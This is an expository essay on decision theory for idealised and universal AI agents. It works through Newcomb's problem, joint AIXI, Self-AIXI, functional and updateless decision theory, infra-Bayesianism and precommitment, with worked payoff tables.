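An evidential theorist can reply, as in the case of deliberate overeating, that the statistics do not apply to this agent. Infected or not, an agent that follows the evidential formula leaves the kitten alone, so leaving it alone is not evidence that the agent is healthy, unless the parasite disturbs the agent's calculation. If the agent had accurate statistics about agents like itself, it would find no link between petting and infection, and would pet the kitten. Everitt and colleagues rule out this reply by assuming that the agent's model is accurate in the ways that matter to it.

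The two evidential agents act differently in the version with a doctor, who charges 4 to remove the parasite. An agent that stays away from the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy, but only a fifth of the time if it is infected. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone. The action-evidential agent values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays for treatment. The policy-evidential agent already counts its plan not to pet as a sign of health, even though it may never meet a kitten. This raises its value for staying away to about −3.5, so it doesn't pay.

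Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, causal decision theory fails in Newcomb's problem and both evidential theories fail in the toxoplasmosis problem, so Everitt and colleagues don't accept any of the three as final.

### A universal agent that predicts itself

All these calculations start from a hand-written model. A universal agent instead needs a prior that lets it learn the link between its actions and the hidden state. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study the most direct way to provide such a prior, in a variant of AIXI they call *joint AIXI*.

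Joint AIXI's programs take no input. Each one prints a complete record of a life, in which actions and percepts alternate, and a program's weight again halves with every extra bit. Let *w*ᵢ be the prior weight of hypothesis *i* and νᵢ the probability it gives to a record. Joint AIXI forecasts the next percept as follows:

$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h,a,e)}{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}$$

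The denominator contains the action that joint AIXI is considering. When it considers one-boxing, hypotheses under which it was likely to one-box gain weight, and hypotheses under which it was likely to two-box lose weight. Ordinary AIXI keeps the same weights whichever action it considers. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe joint AIXI's forecasts as encoding a kind of sequential action-evidential decision theory. The theory is not policy-evidential, because joint AIXI does not condition on the decisions it intends to make later.

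Suppose that joint AIXI has watched a very good predictor and strongly expects itself to take both boxes. Its remaining weight might be spread like this:

| What the program prints next | Share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Two-boxing, then an empty box | 98.98% |
| One-boxing, then a full box | 1% |
| Two-boxing, then a full box | 0.01% |
| One-boxing, then an empty box | 0.01% |

To value one-boxing, joint AIXI looks only at the programs that print one-boxing. About 99% of their weight goes with a full box, so one-boxing is worth about $990,100. The programs that print two-boxing nearly all go with an empty box, which makes two-boxing worth about $1,100. Joint AIXI takes one box, although it was almost 99% sure that it would take two. An ordinary AIXI that also put the chance of a full box at 1.01%, but had only fixed-contents programs, would value one-boxing at $10,100 and two-boxing at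 $11,100. (The shares are invented for illustration.)

Part of the 2014 online dispute over AIXI's single play came from confusing AIXI with joint AIXI. One side assumed that AIXI's programs output actions as well as percepts, in which case enough evidence of the predictor's skill does lead to one-boxing. But AIXI's programs take the action as input, so this conclusion applies to joint AIXI instead.

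Learning how the predictor works also affects the two agents differently. A program that simulates the physical world includes the agent's hardware. In ordinary AIXI, this program fixes the opaque box's contents when the predictor examines the hardware, then accepts either action as input, which favours two-boxing. In joint AIXI, the same hardware also produces the action, so the choice and the contents match without any special rule, and a mismatch needs an explanation.

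This advantage has limits. Joint AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can contain an exact copy of it, and the simulated hardware can at best approximate it. And if joint AIXI can already work out the forecast from what it has seen, every program with appreciable weight gives the boxes the same contents. Conditioning on the action then changes nothing, so joint AIXI takes both boxes.

### Whether joint AIXI learns that the contents match

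Predicting its own actions may make joint AIXI worse at learning. AIXI's hypotheses only have to predict percepts, but joint AIXI's also have to predict its actions, which no program can generate. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask whether joint AIXI still learns to predict percepts in the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions.

Their test environment is about as simple as an environment can be. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and its reward is the number that it has just output. This has the same structure as repeated play against a perfect predictor, if 1 stands for one-boxing and finding the money and 0 stands for two-boxing and finding an empty box. (The comparison with Newcomb's problem is not theirs.)

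Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls towards zero. AIXI's mixture keeps this probability above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are, because a program that copies the action to the reward always has some weight. AIXI's total surprise at the rewards is therefore bounded, while joint AIXI's can grow without limit. In Newcomb's problem, a player could make a sequence of choices that keeps joint AIXI from ever fully trusting that the boxes' contents match the choice.

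The harmful sequence of actions has to be uncomputable, which makes the result less damaging. Joint AIXI is also uncomputable, so it might produce such a sequence, but nobody has shown that it would. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well when it picks its own actions.

Wyeth and Hutter also find a partial repair. The universal mixture's probabilities can add up to less than one because some programs stop printing. If joint AIXI rescales its forecasts at every step so that they add up to one, it learns every deterministic environment in which the percepts never stop, meaning that its probability for the correct next percept approaches one whatever the actions are. This covers a perfect predictor but not one that errs at random 1% of the time. Wyeth and Hutter think the repair is unlikely to extend to random environments, but the problem is open.

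They also mention a hybrid of AIXI and joint AIXI. Each hypothesis predicts the percept given the action, as in joint AIXI, but only percepts change the hypotheses' relative weights, as in AIXI. For example, a hypothesis in which a hidden coin toss settles both the choice and the box's contents predicts a full box after one-boxing and an empty one after two-boxing, so it favours one-boxing. But considering one-boxing does not increase that hypothesis's weight relative to the others. The hybrid always gives the actual percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so it avoids joint AIXI's failure in the test environment. Whether it one-boxes depends on how much weight hypotheses like the coin-toss one have, much as AIXI's choice depends on its action-dependent programs.

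### Why predicting oneself is not enough

An agent can predict its own actions perfectly well and still see no connection between them and the box. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, state exactly what else it needs. Their agents have beliefs about *universes*, each of which describes the agent's own behaviour together with everything around it. An agent updates these beliefs after each action as well as after each percept. Let ρ be its weighted mixture of universes. To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps ρ's forecasts of percepts and replaces ρ's forecasts of its own actions with π:

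$$\rho^{\pi}(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\rho(e_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)$$

Here *h* with the subscript < *k* is the history before step *k*. An *embedded best response* is a policy with the highest expected reward under this distribution. It follows action-evidential theory because ρ predicts each percept conditional on the action. Meulemans and colleagues chose this over a causal version because it gives agents more ways to cooperate, and because today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions.

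We can split each universe into a policy and an environment. The agent's beliefs are *decoupled* if the prior weight of every pair is the policy's weight times the environment's weight, and *coupled* otherwise. The table shows two priors for Newcomb's problem that assign the same probability to the agent one-boxing and the same probability to the box being full.

| Universe | Coupled prior | Decoupled prior |
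|---|---|---|
| One-boxer, full box | 49.5% | 25% |
| One-boxer, empty box | 0.5% | 25% |
| Two-boxer, full box | 0.5% | 25% |
| Two-boxer, empty box | 49.5% | 25% |
| **Value of one-boxing** | **$990,000** | **$500,000** |
| **Value of two-boxing** | **$11,000** | **$501,000** |

With the decoupled prior, an agent that one-boxes learns that it is a one-boxer but learns nothing about what is in the box. Meulemans and colleagues prove the general result that, in universes where every history has nonzero probability, an agent with decoupled beliefs that plays an embedded best response behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that doesn't predict itself.

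Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues designed Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, to replace most of AIXI's planning with learning. It has one mixture over environments, ξ, and another over policies, ζ. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward under ξ, assuming it will afterwards behave as ζ predicts. Its beliefs are decoupled, because its percepts change only the weights in ξ and its actions change only the weights in ζ.

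Self-AIXI therefore doesn't gain the link that one-boxing needs. At its last step there is no later behaviour to predict, so ζ drops out of the calculation and Self-AIXI compares the expected reward of each action under ξ, as AIXI does. With the same environment programs and weights, it takes the same boxes as AIXI. Catt and colleagues also prove that its expected performance approaches AIXI's over time, assuming that its policy mixture includes its own policy and that its estimates for actions it does not take are reasonable.

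In repeated play, self-prediction might even delay one-boxing. AIXI values a trial of one-boxing partly because it could use the result in many later rounds. If Self-AIXI has always taken both boxes, ζ may predict that it will keep doing so even after a successful trial, which would make the trial look much less valuable. A self-model that had learned that the agent switches to whichever action yields more reward would not have this effect.

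Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over whole universes, by contrast, is always coupled. A universe that contains two similar agents has a shorter description than one that contains two unrelated agents, because one piece of code can serve for both. A predictor that works by modelling the player shares code with the player in the same way. In the four-universe example, very little coupling is enough to favour one-boxing, since the 50.05% threshold applies again if the beliefs are otherwise even. But the coupling has to link one-boxers with full boxes, and the theorem does not guarantee this for any particular game, since a prior can also link one-boxers with empty boxes.

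Meulemans and colleagues apply the idea to the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. As in Newcomb's problem, an agent gets more by defecting, whatever the copy does. But an agent that is sure the copy will make the same choice compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

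The copy need not be exact. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *c*, cooperating is worth 2*c* and defecting is worth *c* + 3(1 − *c*), so cooperating is better when *c* is above 75%. This threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because the gain from defecting is larger relative to the amount that depends on the other player's choice.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games, agents of this kind converge, up to a small error, to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how much the others resemble it. The theorem requires every agent's hypotheses to include the true universe, which contains the agent itself. Joint AIXI does not meet this condition, so Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles or a similar construction of their own. Similar agents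 can cooperate in such an equilibrium, whereas ordinary game theory rules out cooperation in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

### When the agent is sure what it will do

The evidential value of an action is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't take that action. The probability of a full box given one-boxing is the probability of one-boxing and finding a full box, divided by the probability of one-boxing. If the agent is certain that it will two-box, both of those probabilities are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. An agent that predicts its own choice with certainty before choosing therefore can't compare one-boxing with two-boxing.

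Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action some probability in every hidden state. In their Newcomb example, ε must therefore be above zero, which excludes a perfect predictor. They acknowledge that this model doesn't match the agent's real policy, which is deterministic. Meulemans and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call a *grain of uncertainty*, and point out that adding one universe in which everything happens at random satisfies it. Joint AIXI needs no extra assumption, because its universal mixture gives every finite record some probability.

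These repairs make the formula well defined, but they do not ensure a sensible answer. In the example with ε at 0.01, suppose the agent no longer starts with even odds on the box's contents, perhaps because it has been predicting its own choice. The probability of each action given the contents stays the same.

| Chance of a full box before considering the action | Chance of a full box given one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
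|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1% | 50% | $500,000 | $1,102 |
| 0.1% | 9% | $90,164 | $1,010 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | $989 | $1,000 |

In the last row, the agent is so sure of an empty box that it treats one-boxing as a slip that the predictor did not foresee, and it takes both boxes. Strong confidence in a full box has the same effect. If the agent is 99.999% sure that the box is full, two-boxing looks like a slip in the other direction and is worth about $11 more than one-boxing. (The figures apply Bayes' rule to the example by Everitt and colleagues, who use only the first row.)

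An agent that is confident the opaque box is empty can therefore stay confident, because it takes both boxes and finds that box empty. But an agent that is sure enough the box holds the million has a reason to take the extra $1,000 as well, which undermines its confidence. The agent avoids both cases if its model gives the predictor 99% accuracy for each action, however unlikely the action is. This is the usual reading of Newcomb's problem, but an agent that learns from experience may not arrive at such a model, especially if it has seldom taken one of the actions.

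For a universal agent, the value of an unlikely action depends on which hypotheses account for it. Suppose joint AIXI is almost certain that it will two-box and find an empty box. Some of the programs that print one-boxing describe an agent whose one-boxing the predictor foresaw, so the box is full. Others describe a two-boxer whose output was reversed by a last-minute fault, so the box is empty. One-boxing has the higher value if the programs with a full box hold more than 0.1% of the total weight of the programs that print one-boxing. If each explanation has one main program, the program with the foreseen one-boxer can be up to nine bits longer than the program with the fault and one-boxing still has the higher value. This is the same margin as for AIXI's action-dependent programs.

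A universe of pure chance can distort the result in the other direction. If it supplies nearly all the remaining probability of one-boxing, and it makes a full box as likely as an empty one, the agent will value one-boxing at $500,000 and take one box without having learned anything about the predictor.

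## Agents that compare policies instead of actions

An agent can also reach one-boxing by comparing policies. It lists the policies it could have, works out how much an agent with each one would earn given the predictor's response to that policy, and picks the best. If the predictor is reliable, the one-boxing policy earns far more than the two-boxing policy, so the agent picks one-boxing.

### What changes in the formula

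AIXI's search over policies picks the same boxes as its search over actions, because each environment program *q* receives only the actions that the policy *p* outputs:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\sum_{q}w(q)\,V^{p,\,q}$$

To let the world respond to the policy itself, we replace *q* with *q*(*p*), the environment that the program sets up after reading the whole of *p*:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\sum_{q}w(q)\,V^{p,\,q(p)}$$

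The two formulas agree if no program uses the policy it reads. The earlier coloured-light example shows what the change does. Suppose the light turns red or green with equal probability, and a perfect predictor fills the opaque box if the player would one-box on green.

| On green | On red | Value if the contents follow the policy | Value if the box has a fixed 50% chance of being full |
|---|---|---|---|
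| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | **$1,000,500** | $500,500 |
| Two-box | One-box | $500 | $500,500 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | **$501,000** |

Both columns show rankings of the same four policies, and both searches are exhaustive. The top policy differs only because the payoffs depend on the policy in one column but not the other.

For the agent to one-box in Newcomb's problem, programs that respond to the policy still need more than 0.1% of the weight, just as AIXI's action-dependent programs do. But they should reach that share more easily. In AIXI, a program that simulates the predictor's examination of the player needs an exception to make the boxes' contents depend on its input. A program that reads the policy first can build a player with that policy and let the predictor examine it, so a better understanding of the predictor no longer favours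 two-boxing. This follows from the changed formula, not from a published theorem. The agent cannot test such a program by trying out policies, since it has only one policy in its whole life, so it has to rely on other players' results or on what it knows about the predictor.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed the idea that became *updateless decision theory*. Dai imagines an artificial agent that knows its own source code *S*, receives an input *X* containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. The world is a program that runs *S* as a subroutine, and every part of the world that runs *S* on *X* gets the same output. In Newcomb's problem, the world runs *S* once to forecast the choice and once to make it, so the same output determines both.

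One of Dai's examples is *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays gains $4,950 on average, while one that refuses gains nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, CDT and EDT agents refuse, because paying would only lose them $100. Dai's agent pays because it never sets the probability of tails to zero, which is why the theory is called updateless.

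An updateless agent can still use evidence, because its policy can prescribe different outputs for different inputs. Dai shows this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. The agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red, and the best policy gives 50% at first and 44% after one red ball is drawn, as Bayesian updating does. Dai's first version of the agent chose an output for the input it had received. A later version chooses the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks up the output for its input.

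*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is a close relative. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*). In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on the same function, although the choice does not cause the forecast. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) call this link *subjunctive dependence*. A forum post, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, gives the example of someone who predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. The person and the calculator agree because both compute the same sum.

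An agent that compares policies can choose differently from an evidential agent, which treats its own action as evidence about the world. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an investor who sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost $150 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether the scandal is real sends a demand for $100 million if and only if there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or there is a scandal and the investor would refuse. An evidential agent that receives the demand pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But a policy of paying loses $100.2 million on average, while a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million. The policy of paying does worse because it brings the demand 99.6% of the time and never prevents a scandal.

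### Where each theory intervenes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows where these theories differ. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has a node for the decision *D*, one for the prediction *P* and one for the utility *U*. A *mechanised* graph adds a node for the mechanism that governs each of these. The mechanism behind *D*, written D̃, is the agent's decision rule. Arrows lead from D̃ to *U* along two paths, one through *D* and the other through the predictor's mechanism and then *P*.

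EDT conditions on the decision *D*, which is evidence about the rule D̃ that produced it and therefore about the prediction. CDT sets *D* from outside, which cuts the arrow from D̃ to *D*, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction. FDT sets D̃, which affects the utility through both the decision and the prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues sort six theories by two further choices. An *updateful* theory evaluates the decision given what the agent has observed, while an *updateless* theory evaluates the rule without conditioning on observations. A theory that intervenes can use either a physical or a logical graph. Changing the agent's rule changes one machine in a physical graph, but every machine that runs the same source code in a logical graph.

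| Theory | What it evaluates | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | *U* given *D* and the observations | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | *U* given do(*D*) and the observations | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, in a logical graph | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | *U* given D̃ | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
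| Updateless CDT | *U* given do(D̃) | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | As updateless CDT, in a logical graph | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

The row for updateless CDT shows that a small change is enough to make an agent one-box. An updateless CDT agent considers only physical causes, and it one-boxes because it intervenes on the rule that the predictor examined instead of on the later act. The logical graph makes a difference when the agent faces a copy of itself, because the copy's rule is not a physical effect of the agent's own.

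### When both boxes are transparent

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player sees whether the million is there before choosing. This is a harder test for one-boxers, since the choice can no longer be evidence about the contents.

The predictor's rule needs care. If it fills the box when it expects one-boxing, a player can one-box exactly when the box is empty, and every forecast will be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast what the player would do *on seeing a full box*. That is a fact about the player's rule, so the player's response to an empty box cannot contradict it. With a 99% predictor, the four policies have these values:

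| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |

In 99% of cases, the best policy gives up $1,000 that the agent can see. EDT and CDT both two-box because doing so pays $1,000 more given either observation, so they end up with a policy worth $11,000.

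AIXI two-boxes here too, unless it gives enough weight to programs in which the visible money vanishes at the last moment. Joint AIXI has the same problem.

### Supposing that a fixed program does something else

To compare policies, an agent has to suppose that its decision procedure outputs one-boxing and then suppose that it outputs two-boxing. A deterministic program has only one output for a given input, so at least one of these suppositions is mathematically false, like supposing that 34 + 42 is 77. Soares and Fallenstein call the reasoning this needs *logical counterfactuals*, and conclude that nobody has a satisfactory account of them.

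One approach gives the agent's algorithm its own node in a graph and traces the effects of changing it. The graph must then include every place where the algorithm matters, such as a copy written in another programming language, an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time, or an opponent that relies on a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for finding such places in a detailed description of the world.

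Their other approach uses proofs instead of a graph. Let *A* be the agent's program and *E* a program that computes the outcome in a world containing *A*. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a policy such that standard arithmetic proves *E* has that outcome if *A* outputs that policy. It adopts the first such policy it finds. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it finds no proof that either policy leads to $1,001,000, but it finds one that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, so it one-boxes.

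But in logic, a false statement implies anything. Suppose a program always outputs Low and gets 1, while the outcomes for Medium and High are 2 and 3. We can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't output Medium, so we can also prove that if it outputs Medium, the outcome is 3. The search may therefore recommend Medium as the best policy, though Medium is worth only 2.

The method avoids this problem when the program under study is the search itself. If there were a proof in arithmetic that the search would not choose some policy, the search would find a spurious proof that this policy has the best outcome and choose it, contradicting the first proof. Since arithmetic is consistent, there can be no proof that the search would not choose a given policy. The method still needs a halting oracle, and it can only use outcomes that it can prove. In a world with chance, the agent would have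 to condition on its program producing an output that it does not produce, which brings back the division by zero that occurs in EDT.

Greater predictive power can also hurt an agent that compares policies. In one game, a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each gets that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows that the agent can simulate people writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets less than its simpler opponent, much as AIXI loses by simulating the predictor.

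Learning these links from experience is a separate difficulty. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) says the biggest open problem in FDT is the lack of a method for detecting them in raw data. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal agent could in principle run a trial that randomly assigns actions to similar agents in a way the predictor could not foresee. An updateless CDT agent would assign decision rules instead. They know of no corresponding experiment for changing what a piece of source code computes everywhere at once. Updateless EDT needs only records of how agents with different rules fared, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

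In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that one-boxes, which is possible because such agents can exist. This would bring FDT closer to the search in the formula above, in which a program reads a policy as input without anyone having to suppose that mathematics is different. A designer would still have to decide which parts of the world change with the policy.

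### Judging a policy by its worst case

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, gives an agent another way to handle a world that responds to its policy. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, introduces it as a way to deal with cases where the true environment lies outside everything the agent can consider, or where the environment simulates what the agent will do later. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what will happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions with no probabilities attached to its members. The agent values each policy by its expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest value.

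For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the set contains one environment in which the predictor expects one-boxing and another in which it expects two-boxing. Given only this set, a worst-case agent would two-box, since one-boxing might pay nothing and two-boxing pays at least $1,000. The framework therefore adds a rule that an action contradicting the prediction earns infinite reward.

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
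|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case is never an infinite reward, so the agent ignores the contradictory cases and one-boxes. AIXI's stopping programs contain the same contradictions, but AIXI counts them as zero reward, so they lower an action's value. Deleting the two contradictory entries by hand would lead to the same choice, so the infinite reward is not an independent argument for one-boxing. It is a technical device that lets a designer use environments that receive only actions to describe a world that responds to the policy.

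With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, this device fails. Suppose the agent's policy is to one-box if the box is full. In the worst environment, the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction or collects the infinite reward. The policy is worth $1,000 at most, no more than always two-boxing. A predictor that sometimes errs solves the problem, because the agent then has some chance of contradicting any wrong belief about its policy. Even a tiny chance of infinite reward has infinite expected value, so the worst case is now an environment where the predictor expects the agent's actual policy. If the errors are rare enough, the agent one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty.

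In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presented what its research team describes as the first working proof of concept. In the team's Newcomb test, the visible box held $1 and the opaque one held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability *p* of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy α read *p* and forecast one-boxing with probability

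$$p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$$

Always one-boxing is then worth 10α dollars, and always two-boxing is worth 11 − 10α. The two values are equal when the accuracy is 55%. The team varied the accuracy from 50% to 100% and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent two-boxed below 55%, one-boxed above it, and earned the best possible average reward throughout.

The result confirms that the program works, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism as a theory of choice. The team gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Because the environment was known, the worst-case rule also appears to have made no difference, and an ordinary expected-value maximiser with the same policy-dependent payoffs would have chosen the same way. The team compared the agent with CDT and EDT by argument, without simulating either theory on this problem. The team reports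 that the approach also finds the best policy in versions of Death in Damascus and a coordination game, some of which require randomising.

The worst-case rule did matter in a separate test without a predictor. The agent repeatedly chose between two arms, and in risky worlds the arm that usually gave the higher reward sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that began 99% sure of a safe world had a median shortfall of 609.6 from the best policy, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a shortfall of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. The program handles only problems with a single state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and its shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

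### Whether the best policy prescribes the best act

A causal theorist can accept every figure in the transparent-box table and still take both boxes. The table ranks policies by how they do on average, before anyone has seen the boxes, but the player can already see the million dollars, which will not disappear. Schwarz makes this objection with a blackmail example. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face such a choice again. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because a blackmailer who can predict this well seldom blackmails people who refuse. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

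William MacAskill objects to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. According to a reply, *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that FDT violates *guaranteed payoffs*, the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the better one. In his example, the agent must take one of two open boxes and can see a live bomb in one of them. FDT can recommend taking the box with the bomb if a predictor would almost never have put one there for an agent with that policy.

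Defenders of policy selection reply that agents who select policies rarely face the situations in which their choices look bad. The bomb appears only when the predictor errs, and a good policy can do badly in an unlikely case. This reply works less well for transparent boxes, where the one-boxer gives up $1,000 in nearly every game. For that case, defenders argue that the player sees the million only because they are someone who will leave the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues add that EDT and CDT agents would themselves accept a binding commitment to one-box on seeing a full box, if offered one before the prediction. An agent that acts as it would have committed itself to act gets the same $990,010 without the offer.

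Schwarz agrees that such effects matter to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. He denies that they settle what a player should do now, and he doubts that FDT would always be the engineer's best choice, since somebody might reward causal agents and punish users of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to problems where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, which excludes cases where somebody punishes agents just for using FDT. Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, the man would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them. A causal agent in his position would stay childless and be happier.

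A causal theorist can also one-box without adopting a new theory if, as Neal argues, the player may be the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study generalisations of this idea in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). With transparent boxes, one-boxing is the better act for a player who sees the million and cares only about the real winnings, even if the chance of being the simulation is only about 0.1%. The causal theorist still takes both boxes if the predictor does not simulate the player. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

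## Why a two-boxer would change itself, and into what

A causal agent that would take both boxes today can still want to be a one-boxer when the next predictor examines it, without changing its mind about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor has not yet gathered its information, becoming a one-boxer causes the predictor to fill the opaque box.

### The case for changing

The argument has five steps:

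1. The agent expects to face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor has not yet gathered its information.
2. The predictor will examine the agent as it is at that moment and forecast its choice reliably.
3. Being a one-boxer during the examination will therefore cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box.
4. The agent can turn itself into a one-boxer, and the change will last until it has chosen.
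5. The change therefore brings about a gain of nearly $1,000,000 and costs the agent the visible $1,000, so a causal agent changes itself.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines people who have evolved the ability to make irrevocable resolutions. Such a person can resolve to one-box before the predictor arrives. Yudkowsky holds that every decision theory recommends this, though once the contents are fixed, a causal agent will wish it could take both boxes.

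With a 99% accurate predictor, changing itself to one-box raises a two-boxer's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. If the change costs $1, it is worthwhile as long as the agent thinks it has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of ever playing.

The third step separates Newcomb's problem from the medical cases that two-boxers compare it to. In Yudkowsky's version, which works like the toxoplasmosis problem, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum protects them. Resolving in advance to avoid gum would not change anybody's genes, so a causal agent has no reason to do it. Yudkowsky concludes that the two problems differ in structure even for a causal agent. A two-boxer can accept this and reply that the difference disappears once the predictor has acted, because the contents of the boxes are then as fixed as the genes.

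The fourth step is the hardest to satisfy. A causal agent would do best to look like a one-boxer during the examination and then take both boxes. Suppose it plans to do this, and an otherwise perfect predictor notices the plan with probability *d*. The agent then earns $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*d* on average, compared with $1,000,000 for sincere one-boxing. Planning to switch is therefore better only if *d* is below 0.1%, so against a reliable predictor the agent has to really become a one-boxer.

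A promise is not enough, for the same reason. In a case called Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will give somebody stranded in the desert a lift only if they will pay $100 on reaching town. A comment under Chappell's post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* points out that a causal agent would promise to pay while planning to refuse. A driver who can detect that plan will not give the agent a lift. In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs something that still binds it at the moment of choice, such as a friend with a gun who will shoot if it takes both boxes. If the friend leaves before the choice, a causal agent takes both boxes, and the predictor will have foreseen that too.

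### A contract that costs $300,000

Everitt and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent can pay $300,000 before playing to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In their model, signing makes the predictor forecast one-boxing. They calculate the value of each plan for a predictor that is 99% accurate about agents that don't sign.

| Plan | Value to the evidential agents | Value to the causal agent |
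|---|---|---|
| Sign and one-box | $700,000 | **$700,000** |
| Sign and two-box | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse and one-box | **$990,000** | $500,000 |
| Refuse and two-box | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The causal agent signs the contract and then takes one box. It is still following CDT, because the fine for two-boxing is larger than the visible $1,000. With a full box, one-boxing now pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $999,000. With an empty box, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing loses $1,000, so one-boxing dominates. If the fine were only $500, two-boxing would still dominate, and the agent would be paying for a contract that it would then break.

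Both evidential agents refuse to sign. They expect to one-box anyway, so the contract would cost them $290,000 in expected value for nothing.

The table understates how much a causal agent should be willing to pay. It gives the agent even odds of a full box if it refuses, but an agent that knows it will take both boxes, and that the predictor is 99% accurate, should expect a full box only 1% of the time. If *p* is the chance of a full box without the contract, signing is worthwhile at any price below

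$$999{,}000-1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

The agent will pay up to $499,000 if *p* is one half, and up to $989,000 if *p* is 1%. If it is more than 69.9% confident of finding the box full without signing, it will turn down the $300,000 contract, even though a reliable predictor would then leave the box empty.

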